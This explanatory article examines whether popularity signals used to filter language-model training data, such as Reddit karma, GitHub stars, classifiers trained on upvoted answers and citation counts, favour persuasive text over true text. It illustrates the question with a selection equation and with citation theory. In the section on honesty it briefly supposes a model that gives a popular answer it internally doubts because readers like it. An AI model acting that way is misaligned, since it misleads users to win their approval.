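# Do popularity-based data filters select for persuasiveness rather than truth?

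## What is a popularity filter, and where is one used?

A popularity filter is a rule for choosing the text used to train a language model. It keeps a document because people upvoted, shared, starred, linked to or cited it, or because a small program rates it as similar to documents that people favoured. A count of human attention or approval, such as upvotes or links, is called a popularity signal. The text that the filter keeps forms the training corpus, from which the model learns to predict the next word. Corpus builders use popularity because they have billions of pages to sort, too many for people to read, and votes and links are judgements that people have already made.

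What people approve of only partly overlaps with what is true. This raises a worry that combines three claims: that popularity is a weak sign of truth, that selecting on popularity makes a corpus less accurate, and that a model trained on the result becomes less honest. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because a filter that relies on a weak sign might still leave a corpus more accurate than the raw web. The second doesn't imply the third either, since a model that has learned false beliefs may report them in good faith.

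### Why most crawled text never reaches a model

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a public testbed for comparing ways of selecting training text. They extracted 200 billion documents from the archive's crawls of 2013 to 2022, a total of 240 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads). Much of the archived text is not prose. One of their sample pages is a list of flea markets that the *New York Times* printed in 1990; in the archive's plain-text version, login prompts, section menus and subscription links surround the list. Over a sample of 900,000 pages, the archive's plain text averaged 6,580 characters a page, and an extractor that strips out menus and notices reduced the average to 3,227. *Data, Data, and Data*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Held, describes most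 of the crawl as "garbage (or worse)".

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists how many documents remained after each stage of data preparation. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6 per cent of them with simple rules. These were blocklists of spam and adult sites, length limits, checks for excessive symbols or repetition, and a test for English. Removing duplicates cut the remaining 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The final training mix drew on 3.15 billion, about one in eighty of the original documents.

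Most of this removal has little to do with popularity. A popularity filter normally works on pages that have already passed the cleaning steps, so it chooses among readable texts. One exception is the number of copies of a text on the web, which is a sign of popularity. *Olmo 3* cites earlier work in which texts with more copies tended to be of somewhat higher quality. The team deliberately discarded that signal and instead repeated selected pages according to a classifier's score.

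### Thresholds on votes and stars

The simplest popularity filter is a minimum count. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) used one in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which introduced OpenAI's model GPT-2. They wanted a corpus as large and varied as possible. They considered Common Crawl, but found the same unintelligible documents that earlier researchers had reported, and judged that paying people to filter a whole crawl would cost far too much. Instead they relied on Reddit, a site where users post links and vote on them. They collected every outside page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma, a score that rises with upvotes and falls with downvotes. This gave 45 million links. After extracting the text, removing duplicates and cleaning, they had slightly more than 8 million documents, about 40 gigabytes, which they named WebText. They excluded Wikipedia because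 many test sets draw on it.

A threshold of three karma removes posts that readers ignored or disliked, but it is too low to select only viral ones. Users vote on the post rather than the linked page, so they can upvote a headline without opening the link. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the public announcement of GPT-2, treats the score as a rough indicator of whether users found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny", and does not claim that it indicates accuracy. Held adds that sampling evenly from upvoted links gives extra weight to the genres that Reddit users like, such as news.

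Some code corpora use the same kind of rule. They include only projects from the code-hosting site GitHub that have a minimum number of stars, which are bookmarks users add to projects they like or want to find again.

### Classifiers trained on popular text

A vote threshold can only be applied to pages that somebody has voted on. Eight million documents were enough for GPT-2, but by Held's figures the corpus for its successor, GPT-3, was about forty times as large. To build it, OpenAI used a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by their similarity to a chosen set of good examples. According to Held, the classifier learned to distinguish the GPT-2 corpus from raw Common Crawl by the words in each document. OpenAI then ran it over the crawl and kept the pages that it misclassified as GPT-2 training data. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of whose websites such filters exclude,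 lists Wikipedia and books alongside Reddit-linked pages as the good examples. It also reports that the GPT-3 filter sampled pages according to their scores instead of applying a fixed cutoff, so low-scoring pages had some chance of getting in.

Others copied the design. *Data Caricatures* (2025), an analysis of how corpora represent African American Language, reports that the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, used OpenWebText for its good examples and Common Crawl for its bad ones. OpenWebText is a public reconstruction of WebText, so the 3-karma rule indirectly affected the filtering of many pages that had never been shared on Reddit. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) instead used a classifier trained to tell pages that Wikipedia cites as references from random pages, and discarded those that did not look like references. Wikipedia editors add references to support claims, which is at least closer to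 a judgement of accuracy than an upvote is.

Unlike a threshold, a classifier scores how closely a page resembles the text it was trained to favor. A page therefore passes or fails on its wording, however many people liked it. The procedure does not include a check for accuracy, though researchers have since tested whether the scores track accuracy anyway. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, shows how literally to take "resembles". It reports that the DataComp-LM classifier, whose training text is English, gave non-English websites a median score of 0.29 and English ones 0.0005. The gap arose because the classifier was scoring text outside the range it was trained on, and presumably not because the non-English sites were hundreds of times better.

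That classifier is the best documented of its kind and among the most influential, so this section describes in full how Li and colleagues built it.

1. They cleaned the pool: they stripped menus and notices from the pages, applied rule-based filters against spam and gibberish, and removed near-duplicates.
2. They assembled 200,000 positive examples. Half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers that language models wrote. The other half came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example joined a question to its highest-scoring answer, or to the longest of the top answers if there was a tie. The question needed a score of at least 0, the answer a score of at least 5, and the thread at least 3 comments.
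3. They drew 200,000 negative examples at random from web pages that had passed the rule-based cleaning.
4. They trained fastText, a fast and very simple text classifier, to tell the two sets apart from single words and pairs of adjacent words.
5. They scored every document in the cleaned pool by the probability that it belonged with the positive examples, and kept the top 10 per cent.

The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, holds 3.8 trillion tokens, about 1.6 per cent of the original pool. This share is well below 10 per cent because the last step kept 10 per cent of only the documents that had already passed the cleaning.

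Popularity plays a smaller part in this recipe than its reputation might suggest. Half of the positive examples never received a vote. The minimum scores for the ELI5 examples are modest, although only one answer per thread was chosen, so answers did have to compete for votes. That competition may favor answers that merely sound right, because the person asking doesn't know the answer and many voters presumably don't either, which leaves them badly placed to check. Knowledgeable readers also vote, and how often their preferred answer wins has to be measured.

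The recipe's success also doesn't show that the votes helped. Li and colleagues preferred this mix because it beat Wikipedia, a later version of OpenWebText and a GPT-3-style blend on benchmarks, but those alternatives differ from it in format as well as in votes. The researchers said they were looking for text in the form of instructions and question-answer pairs. The classifier may be useful because it learned what an explanation looks like, in which case the karma scores hardly matter.

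### Votes as preference data

Popularity can also influence a model after the main training run. Developers commonly adjust the model with preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same question with one marked as better. Some train a separate model to predict these marks, then reward the language model for answers that score well. Others adjust the language model on the pairs directly. Human annotators can mark the better answer, but developers can also use existing forum votes by taking two answers from the same thread and marking the one with more votes as better.

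A popularity filter on a corpus removes unpopular texts or makes them rarer, whereas a preference pair uses the less popular text as an example of what the model should avoid. If the losing answer is correct but dull and the winner is lively but wrong, training pushes the model away from the correct answer and towards the error. Filtering a corpus has no such direct effect, which is a reason to keep findings about the two practices separate.

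### Persuasive, reliable, truthful, honest

ELI5 attracts questions like why aeroplane wings produce lift. A familiar but false answer is that air passing over the curved top of the wing has farther to travel, so it must speed up to rejoin the air passing underneath. The two streams do not have to meet again, but the answer is short and easy to picture.

*Persuasiveness* is how well a text gets people to believe or approve of it, whether or not the text is true. The story of the rejoining air is quite persuasive, as its long use in popular explanations shows.

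*Reliability* is the share of checkable claims in a text or source that are correct. If a web page on flight makes ten checkable claims and nine are correct, its reliability is 90 per cent, even if the incorrect one is the story about the wing.

*Truthfulness* is how often a model's statements are true, so the term applies to models and not to texts. A model is untruthful about wings if it tells everyone who asks that wings produce lift because air split at the front edge must rejoin at the back at the same time.

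*Honesty* is also a property of models, and is harder to define. An honest model asserts what its own internal evidence supports and shows its uncertainty. A model that has seen only the false account of lift and repeats it is wrong but not dishonest. If its internal representations favour the correct account and it still gives the popular one because readers tend to like it, it is dishonest, even if the popular account turns out to be right. Training on a corpus full of persuasive errors would most directly produce sincere mistakes, so the claim that it also produces dishonesty needs separate evidence.

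### What open corpora do now

The recipes described so far date from 2019 to 2024. Openly documented corpora have since relied less on popularity, though they still use it. The web pages used to train OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's previous models, came directly from DCLM-Baseline, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a model trained on a given text. For *Olmo 3*, the institute trained a new classifier. Its positive examples still include ELI5 and OpenHermes, but they now also include two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, so upvoted explanations are one of four sources.

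DataComp-LM applied a single score cutoff and counted every page above it equally. The *Olmo 3* team instead sorted its web pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 tiers by classifier score, and repeated the best tiers. In their example, the bottom 40 per cent of pages is dropped and the top 5 per cent appears seven times. Any bias in the classifier therefore affects how often a page appears in the training data, as well as whether it appears at all. Reddit also reaches Olmo 3 through a later stage of training, in which 5.9 per cent of the text consists of multiple-choice questions that a language model wrote from posts and comments in academically relevant Reddit forums.

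Elsewhere, language models have largely replaced votes. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models for phones and similar devices, states that builders now pick the positive examples for classifiers mainly by language-model scoring or by hand. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model, gives a typical procedure. A large model rated a sample of documents from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and the builders then trained a model that needs much less compute to extend those ratings to the whole corpus. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used English corpus, was built in a similar way. For code, *Olmo 3* draws on a collection that selects for educational value, with no mention of stars.

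This removes popularity from the procedure without adding a check for accuracy. A language model asked to rate educational quality may well give high marks to a clear page that repeats the false explanation of lift, in which air parted by a wing must rejoin behind it. Ostendorff still includes the older classifier among ten in current use for choosing training text. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, argues that this type of filtering has become standard without enough scrutiny of its design. It is concerned with benchmarks, because the DataComp-LM classifier strongly favours text that looks like test questions, but the same criticism would apply equally to accuracy.

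A different popularity signal operates before any filter is applied. Common Crawl cannot fetch the entire web, so it sets its priorities largely by harmonic centrality, a measure that is high for a website which many others can reach through few links. Well-connected sites are therefore more likely to be in the archive. Ostendorff finds that centrality is a poor guide to the scores pages receive from quality classifiers. When only a tenth of the pages could be fetched, crawling in order of centrality gathered between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as crawling at random, depending on the classifier. Crawling in order of the scores themselves would have gathered 4 to 8 times as many. For the DataComp-LM classifier, centrality did worse than chance. Part of the reason is language, since the correlation between centrality and that classifier's score was −0.083 over all websites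 but +0.064 among English ones, though both are tiny. Li and colleagues had already tried selecting pages by PageRank, another measure based on links, and found it no better than random selection.

The high-scoring pages in these comparisons are those a classifier rated highly, so the comparisons don't measure truth. They do show that two popularity signals, links from other sites and similarity to upvoted answers, select different pages, so a finding about one signal doesn't automatically apply to another.

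### Do any corpora filter by citations?

Much of the best evidence on whether true claims get more attention comes from studies of scientific citations, so it matters whether anyone uses citations to filter training data. One clear case is *Galactica* (2022), a language model for science. Its builders estimated an impact factor for each journal in their collection, calculated as the average number of citations per paper, and dropped every journal that scored below 1. They also excluded whole fields, including psychology, economics and philosophy, citing concerns about quality. Because they applied the citation filter to whole journals, it kept rarely cited papers in well-cited journals and removed highly cited papers in obscure ones.

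Laï-king and Paroubek (2024), in *Pre-training data selection for biomedical domain adaptation using journal impact metrics*, tested the idea on abstracts from PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. They trained four models on abstracts from the highest-ranked journals, three on the middle of the ranking and two on a random selection, and found no meaningful difference on tests of biomedical language skills, such as recognising the names of diseases. They leave open whether citation-based selection makes a model's claims more or less true.

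Recent builders of training datasets seem not to filter papers by popularity. *Olmo 3* describes filtering its 108 million academic documents for language, spam, personal information and layout, but not by citation count. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) uses a language model to grade papers from 1 to 10 and discards those below 8. The grade does not depend on a paper's later fame. It covers technical soundness, novelty and evidence, but also clarity, organisation and the quality of the writing, so persuasive prose can clearly affect it.

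Citation counts are only an analogy for the filters now in use. The analogy is useful because scholars have counted citations for decades and can check whether heavily cited findings hold up, which nobody has done for the 45 million links behind WebText. It is limited because, unlike most Reddit voters, most people who cite papers are specialists with careers at stake.

### What the laboratories do not disclose

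Therules described so far come from corpora whose builders chose to document them. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it withheld the dataset but published the 3-karma rule, which was enough for outsiders to build a fair copy. By 2024, even that much disclosure was unusual. Li and colleagues observed that the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma released the models but not the training sets, and described the data coarsely at most. Held, who worked on pretraining data for Llama 3 and 4 at Meta, lists both under classifier-based filtering but does not name the positive examples. Whether a classifier filters for popularity depends on those examples, since the same code can be trained on upvoted answers or on textbooks. The companies with the strongest models of 2026 face as much poor text as everyone else, and very likely filter it with classifiers of some sort. The open corpora cannot show whether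 votes still play a part in those classifiers.

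## What does selecting for popularity do to truth in principle?

A filter that keeps popular text selects for whatever made the text popular, which may include accuracy but also includes vivid writing, a good headline and lucky timing. Whether the kept text is truer than the text it came from depends on how these factors combine, and a model with a single equation is enough to work out the main possibilities. The model also shows that some findings that look like proof that selecting for popularity makes text less true would appear even if it had no such effect.

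### One equation

Suppose that a document's popularity, P, is a weighted sum of three ingredients:

P = aT + bR + cE

T is how true the document is, and R is how persuasive it is. E is exposure and luck, which covers everything other than content that brings a text attention, such as the time of posting, the size of the author's following, or the Matthew effect, the tendency of those who already have recognition to receive more. All of these quantities are normally distributed and standardised, so the average document scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. The weights a, b and c measure how much T, R and E influence the people who vote, link or share.

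As an illustration, we can set a = 0.3, b = 0.6 and c² = 0.55, so that persuasiveness counts twice as much as truth and luck accounts for more than half of the variation in popularity. Estimates of the real weight of truth vary a good deal. The squares of the three weights add up to 1, which keeps P standardised as long as the ingredients are unrelated. We also assume, to begin with, that persuasive documents are no more or less likely to be true than dull ones.

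Suppose a filter keeps the most popular tenth of documents, the same share that the DataComp-LM classifier kept in its last step. The cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, and the documents beyond it have a mean popularity of 1.755. With normal curves, a document's expected truth is its popularity multiplied by the correlation between truth and popularity, which here is a. The mean truth of the kept documents is therefore 0.3 × 1.755, or about 0.53. The same calculation for persuasiveness gives 0.6 × 1.755, or about 1.05.

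So the filter makes the corpus more accurate. About 71 per cent of the kept documents are truer than the average document in the pool, compared with 50 per cent before filtering. A filter that could detect truth directly would have raised mean truth by 1.755, so filtering by popularity achieves 30 per cent of the possible gain. But it raises persuasiveness twice as much as truth, so people who defend votes as a crude fact-check and people who complain that votes reward salesmanship can both be right.

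### A trade-off that the filter creates

Truth and persuasiveness were unrelated in the pool. Among the kept documents they correlate at about −0.19, although nobody has rewritten a word.

This happens because a document needs a high total for truth, persuasiveness and luck to pass, so weakness in one must be offset by the others. For example, some pages falsely claim that wings generate lift because the air flowing above and below them must rejoin at the same time. A page that makes this claim persuasively may pass, but a clumsy one probably won't. Errors in the filtered corpus therefore tend to be well written.

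Selection shrinks the variance of P from 1 to 0.169, a loss of 0.831. The covariance of T and R (their correlation before any adjustment for spread) falls by that loss multiplied by each trait's correlation with P, or 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.831 = 0.150, which takes it from 0 to −0.150. The variances of T and R also shrink, to 0.925 and 0.701. Dividing −0.150 by the square root of their product gives a correlation of −0.19.

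This is a selection-induced correlation, also called Berkson's paradox. *Jumping to Conclusions* illustrates it with volleyball. Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but competitive players need one or the other, so the two become linked among players. McElreath (2020), in *The Haunted DAG & The Causal Terror*, a chapter of the textbook *Statistical Rethinking*, applies the idea to science. The most newsworthy studies seem to be the least trustworthy, and McElreath argues that this pattern can arise simply because reviewers care about both qualities, even if exciting topics don't attract careless researchers.

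In the simulation that accompanies the chapter, 200 grant proposals receive random, unrelated scores for newsworthiness and trustworthiness, and the 10 per cent with the highest combined score are funded. Among the 20 funded proposals, the two scores correlate at −0.77. This is much stronger than −0.19, mainly because luck plays no part in which proposals are funded. With very many proposals, the correlation would settle at about −0.71. If luck also supplied 55 per cent of the variation, the correlation would weaken to −0.23, because some proposals that are poor on both counts would be funded.

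The simulation shows that selection could produce the pattern in science, but not whether it does. Among the simulation's winners, the most newsworthy tend to be the least trustworthy, but the winners as a group are still far more trustworthy than the average applicant.

### When average truth falls

So far we have assumed that truth and persuasiveness are unrelated in the pool, but they may well be related. A writer who ignores awkward facts can choose the neatest story, which may make false accounts more persuasive. But true accounts may be more coherent and so convince more people. Let ρ be the correlation between T and R in the pool.

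The covariance of truth with popularity is then a + bρ. The first term is the credit that readers give to truth itself, and the second is what truth gains or loses from the persuasiveness that tends to accompany it. The filter lowers average truth when the sum is negative, which happens when

ρ < −a/b

With the weights above, the critical value of ρ is −0.5. Under a milder conflict, at ρ = −0.3, the top tenth is still 0.22 standard deviations truer than the pool. At ρ = −0.6 the sum is 0.3 − 0.36 = −0.06. The variance of P drops to 0.784, because truth and persuasiveness partly cancel, so its standard deviation is 0.885. Mean truth among the kept documents is −0.06 ÷ 0.885 × 1.755, a fall of about 0.12, while mean persuasiveness still rises by 0.83.

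A correlation of −0.6 seems unlikely across a whole web crawl, which includes many manuals and shop pages. It is more plausible for a narrow subject like miracle cures, where the most appealing claims are often false.

The condition does not depend on luck. More luck in what becomes popular weakens the filter's effect on truth, whether good or bad, but can't reverse it unless luck is itself correlated with truth or falsehood.

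Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach an equivalent formula in more general terms. They treat any proxy as the sum of a goal and a discrepancy, both normal and possibly correlated. Selecting on the proxy harms the goal if the covariance of goal and discrepancy is negative and larger in size than the variance of the goal. Putting 0.3T in place of the goal gives ρ < −a/b again. Their result is reassuring only because they assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which rules out a loss. Popularity is far from meeting that assumption, since in the example truth supplies 9 per cent of the variance of P and everything else supplies 91.

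### Three claims and the evidence each needs

"Popularity selects for persuasion over truth" can mean three things, and they call for different measurements.

It may mean that popularity is only weakly correlated with truth. To measure the correlation, a researcher has to draw documents at random from the whole pool, including unpopular ones, and check their claims. Checking only popular documents would underestimate the correlation, because selecting for popularity hides part of it. In the example with unrelated traits, the correlation is 0.30 in the whole pool but only 0.13 among the kept documents.

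The claim may mean that, among the documents that pass the filter, the more persuasive ones are less accurate. Of the three readings, this is the easiest to check, because the researcher needs only the finished corpus, but it is also the least informative. Persuasiveness and accuracy can be negatively correlated in the corpus even if the filter has made the corpus much more accurate. To find out whether persuasive text is less true in general, the researcher would also have to score the rejected documents.

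The question may also be whether popularity filters cause a net loss of truth. We can test this by comparing the truth of the kept documents with that of a random draw from the same pool. Truth is hard to score, but this comparison doesn't require measuring persuasiveness as well.

Studying only the items that pass a filter is a common mistake. Malviya-Thakur and Mockus (2024), in *The Role of Data Filtering in Open Source Software Ranking and Selection*, report that more than half of the papers they examined from leading conferences chose software projects by some measure of popularity. To show what filtering can do, they modelled the stars of 100,000 randomly sampled projects from each project's age and its numbers of authors, core developers and commits (saved changes to the code). In the full sample, more commits predicted slightly more stars, with a coefficient of 0.023 on logarithmic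 scales, but among projects with ten or more authors, more commits predicted fewer stars, with a coefficient of −0.52.

In that test, Malviya-Thakur and Mockus filtered projects by number of authors rather than stars, because stars were the outcome to be explained and selecting on the outcome would have biased the result. They acknowledge that the reversal may also have occurred because large projects work differently from small ones, so the study doesn't cleanly demonstrate a selection-induced correlation. It does show that a researcher who saw only the large projects would have got the sign wrong for projects in general. Someone who audits a popularity-filtered corpus without its rejects runs the same risk. Malviya-Thakur and Mockus's remedy is to sample projects of every size and weight each group by how common it is.

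### Stricter thresholds

In the model, a stricter cutoff magnifies whatever the filter was already doing.

| Share kept | Mean truth (ρ = 0) | Mean persuasiveness (ρ = 0) | Correlation of the two among the kept (ρ = 0) | Mean truth (ρ = −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.48 | −0.13 | −0.05 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.05 | −0.19 | −0.12 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 1.60 | −0.21 | −0.18 |

If truth and persuasiveness are unrelated, truth keeps rising at half the rate of persuasiveness. This seems to conflict with Goodhart's law, which people usually cite as a reason to distrust hard selection on a proxy. The law comes from Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark about monetary policy, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes. He said that a statistical pattern usually collapses when people start to use it as a means of control.

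Whether the collapse happens depends on how often extreme values occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a proxy that equals a goal plus an independent discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal curve, raising the cutoff keeps improving the goal. If it follows a power law, under which enormous values are far more common, and the goal has an upper limit, the goal first improves as the cutoff rises and then falls back to the average it had with no selection. At very high cutoffs, nearly every surviving document passed because of an extreme discrepancy, so the survivors are on average no better than documents picked at random.

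The attention a text receives can easily behave like this, because attention attracts more attention, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang point to such feedback loops as a source of power laws. A rule that removes ignored posts, like GPT-2's minimum of 3 karma, may therefore select for truth better than one that keeps only viral posts.

Even then, the mean truth of the documents that pass falls only to the pool's average. If truth is independent of everything else in the sum, a truer document is always at least as likely to pass as a less true one, so no cutoff can push the mean lower. The filter can reduce mean truth below the pool's only if truth and the other ingredients are dependent.

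The discrepancy can depend on the goal even when the two are uncorrelated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but extreme discrepancies are more common where the goal is worse. As the cutoff rises, the expected goal falls without limit. In text, false stories might be no more persuasive than true ones on average, but most would be forgettable and a few extremely persuasive. A moderate filter would do no harm, but a very strict one would select those few. The condition ρ < −a/b would not detect this, because it applies to normal distributions and ρ here is zero.

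Tests of real filters provide some evidence on the effects of strictness, though it concerns model performance, not truth. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter and trained models on 40 gigabytes of text each, using filters that discarded between 41 and 93 per cent of documents. As the filter grew stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell, and the best setting differed from task to task. Gao suspects that the fall is due to regressional Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law that arises because proxy and goal are imperfectly correlated.

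Imperfect correlation alone doesn't seem to explain the result, however, because truth rises throughout the table above even though the correlation is only 0.3. Gao's second experiment suggests that a loss of variety is a better explanation. As the filter tightened, the share of text resembling books and medical abstracts dropped, because the classifier had learned to favour text like OpenWebText. A model that scores documents one at a time doesn't account for the variety of the whole corpus.

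Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that a classifier ranks a page by how likely it is in the set of good examples divided by how likely it is in the crawl. The strictest cut therefore favours pages unlike the ordinary web, which need not be the pages most typical of the good examples. The researchers trained models on ever stricter selections, in one case using DataComp-LM's mixture of ELI5 and OpenHermes as the good examples. As selection became stricter, accuracy on school science questions generally rose, but the models' ability to predict the good examples improved and then got worse. If the good examples are upvoted answers, a high score is a proxy for popularity, which is already a proxy for truth. A very strict cut can weaken both the link between score and popularity and the link between popularity and truth.

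The need for strict filters may also be temporary. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Large enough models, trained for long enough, predicted text better after training on the unfiltered sample than on any filtered version. They estimate that training on the full, unfiltered archive would overtake training on data from one standard filter at about 10³⁰ computing operations, some 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Until training runs reach that size, limited compute gives builders good reason to filter.

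### Authors who write for the rule

The analysis above assumes a fixed pool of pages whose authors gave no thought to votes, but people respond to a rule that rewards them. *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both describe a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that includes this case as adversarial Goodhart, in which people game the proxy. The taxonomy also includes extremal Goodhart, where the link between proxy and goal changes at extreme values, and causal Goodhart, where pushing up the proxy does nothing for the goal. Buying upvotes for a false page is an example of causal Goodhart, because it makes the page more popular without making it true.

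In the equation, one standard deviation of persuasiveness adds twice as much popularity as one of truth. Persuasiveness is probably also easier to produce, since writing a new headline takes minutes and checking a claim can take days. If every author gives up half a standard deviation of truth for an equal amount of persuasiveness, each document's popularity rises by 0.15, so each author has reason to make the trade. The average truth of the pool falls by 0.5. The filter still raises it by 0.53, so the kept text is about as true as the average document was before anybody adapted.

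Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model the competition in more detail in *Clickbait vs. Quality*. Creators can raise engagement through quality, which readers like, and through tricks, which they dislike. Readers leave if they expect reading to make them worse off, so creators who use more tricks must also supply more quality to keep their audience. Readers can still end up worse off than if the platform had recommended acceptable items at random.

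This is compatible with the negative correlation that selection produces, because the two effects have different causes. Selecting from a fixed pool lowers the correlation between the traits, while competition for readers can raise it. The sign of the correlation in a finished corpus is therefore weak evidence of how the corpus came about.

The reassuring part of the result also depends on readers noticing poor quality. Immorlica and colleagues give time-consuming fact-checking as an example of investment in quality, but a reader who can't tell that an explanation of lift is wrong has no reason to leave, so its author has no reason to check it. In the survey data on Twitter posts that they used to test their result, angrier posts had somewhat more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement and practically none for non-political posts in the chronological feed.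 This doesn't settle the question, because the test measured quality by favourites, which are themselves a popularity signal.

Probably few people wrote anything in the hope of getting into GPT-2's corpus, but Reddit users were already competing for karma, and a filter based on karma picks up whatever effect that competition had on their posts.

### What the equation leaves out

A single number can't capture how truthful a text is. A page on flight that is wrong only about lift can be highly reliable overall and still be useless to a reader who wants to learn about lift. Much text, such as fiction or advice, makes few claims that can be checked.

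Averages over a whole corpus also hide differences between subjects. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents bearing on exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. Documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that refuted it by at least twelve to one in astronomy, biology and medical genetics, and in world religions they found none that refuted it. On such questions, a filter starts with a pool that is mostly right and would have to favor errors strongly to make it mostly wrong. But few people dispute textbook astronomy, and the ratio may be much worse for diets or vaccines. A filter could make the corpus more accurate on average while making it less accurate on those subjects.

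The weights differ between communities too. In a forum of specialists, truth might have a weight of 0.5 and persuasiveness 0.3. The critical value of ρ would then be −1.67, and since no correlation can go below −1, the filter could not lower average truth under the model's assumptions. Where people vote mainly for entertainment, the weights might be 0.1 for truth and 0.6 for persuasiveness, and any correlation below −0.17 would lower average truth. GPT-2's rule applied the same 3-karma threshold to links from both kinds of forum.

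## Why do some papers get cited far more than others?

A paper's citation count rises by one each time a researcher cites it, whatever the reason. A high count could mean that many specialists found the paper useful or that citing it lends weight to an argument, depending on whether researchers mostly cite work that helped them or cite to persuade readers. Part of any count also has little to do with the paper's content, because a heavily cited paper is easier to find and safer to cite. Since the 1960s, scholars of citation have in effect been arguing about the sizes of a, b and c in the equation P = aT + bR + cE.

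### Citing as paying a debt

The older theory treats a reference as an acknowledgement. Scientists publish their findings for others to use, and colleagues who use a finding credit its author by citing it. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), called a reference a "pellet of peer recognition" and pointed out that scientists regard leaving one out as a kind of theft. According to Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis* (2007), a review of theories of citing, Kaplan gave the first explicit account of citing as a norm in 1965. Kaplan thought that students learned the custom from their professors and from journal practice.

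The normative theory of citing builds on rules of conduct that Merton attributed to scientists in 1942. For instance, they should judge work without regard to its author's rank, sex, race or religion, and should not cite to flatter anyone. If scientists follow these rules, a citation count adds up many specialists' judgements of what was worth using, and the author's fame does not affect it.

Even then, the count would measure usefulness rather than truth. A mistaken paper can suggest a good experiment, and whoever runs the experiment should cite it. Critics also cite the papers they refute, though such references seem to be rare. Nicolaisen reports that Moravcsik and Murugesan classed 14 per cent of the references in 30 physics articles as negative, but the share was only 2 per cent in two later surveys that asked authors about their own references.

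Authors also fail to cite many of the works that influenced them. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, two biologists who doubted the normative theory, read 15 papers on the history of genetics and estimated that the papers needed at least 719 references to cover the influences visible in the text, but they contained only 216. Merton described one cause of such gaps, "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without citing anyone. Some of the best-established truths may therefore get few new citations, while authors still have to cite a source for disputed claims.

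### Citing to persuade

In the 1970s, other sociologists began to describe references as tools of argument. Gilbert argued in "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977) that authors choose the references that will convince their readers. Latour went further in 1987, suggesting that many references might have no bearing on the claim they accompany and be there "just for display". Nicolaisen calls this the social constructivist theory of citing, because its supporters believe that scientists settle disputes by persuading one another.

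If the theory is right, a high citation count indicates that a paper is useful for persuading readers, which doesn't make it false. Gilbert expected authors to favour papers that their readers consider "important and correct", since those are the ones that persuade. Even an author who only wants to win the argument therefore has reason to cite true papers, as long as the readers are competent judges. That incentive is weaker when readers can't easily judge a paper and go by its reputation.

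A gap in citations can also start when readers belong to a camp. White (2014), in *Disciplinarity and the Rhetoric*, quotes Gilbert's observation that authors show allegiance to a section of the scientific community by the papers they choose to cite. A paper that a large school of thought accepts is then likely to collect more references than an equally sound paper from a small one.

The information scientist Howard White divided the persuasion theory into two claims. The first is that authors distort the papers they cite. This certainly happens. In *The Problem of Miscitation in Psychological Science* (2023), Cobb and colleagues judged 9.5 per cent of a sample of psychology citations to be outright mischaracterisations. Such a citation adds to a paper's count for a claim the paper doesn't make.

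The second claim is that authors name-drop, citing established authorities to borrow their credibility. The tests that Nicolaisen reviews mostly count against it. Howard White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation and, if anything, slightly favor the less well known. Moed and Garfield reasoned that authors who keep their reference lists short will retain the references that matter most to them. In all four fields they studied, shorter lists contained a smaller share of authoritative documents, which suggests that these are among the first references authors leave out. Name-dropping could still be a minor motive.

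Baldi (1998) tested the normative and constructivist theories on articles about celestial masers, which are natural sources of intense microwaves in space. He examined which features of an article and its authors made others in the field more likely to cite it. The article's subject, recency and theoretical orientation mattered, but its authors' characteristics seemed to matter little. This favours the normative theory, although Nicolaisen notes that Small and Collins questioned whether the method was adequate.

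Even if Baldi was right, he separated content from status, not truth from persuasiveness. A relevant, recent and well-argued paper about masers could have done as well in his test if it was mistaken as if it was correct. His finding is a reason to think c is small in that field, at least with respect to authors' reputations, but it isn't evidence about whether a is larger than b.

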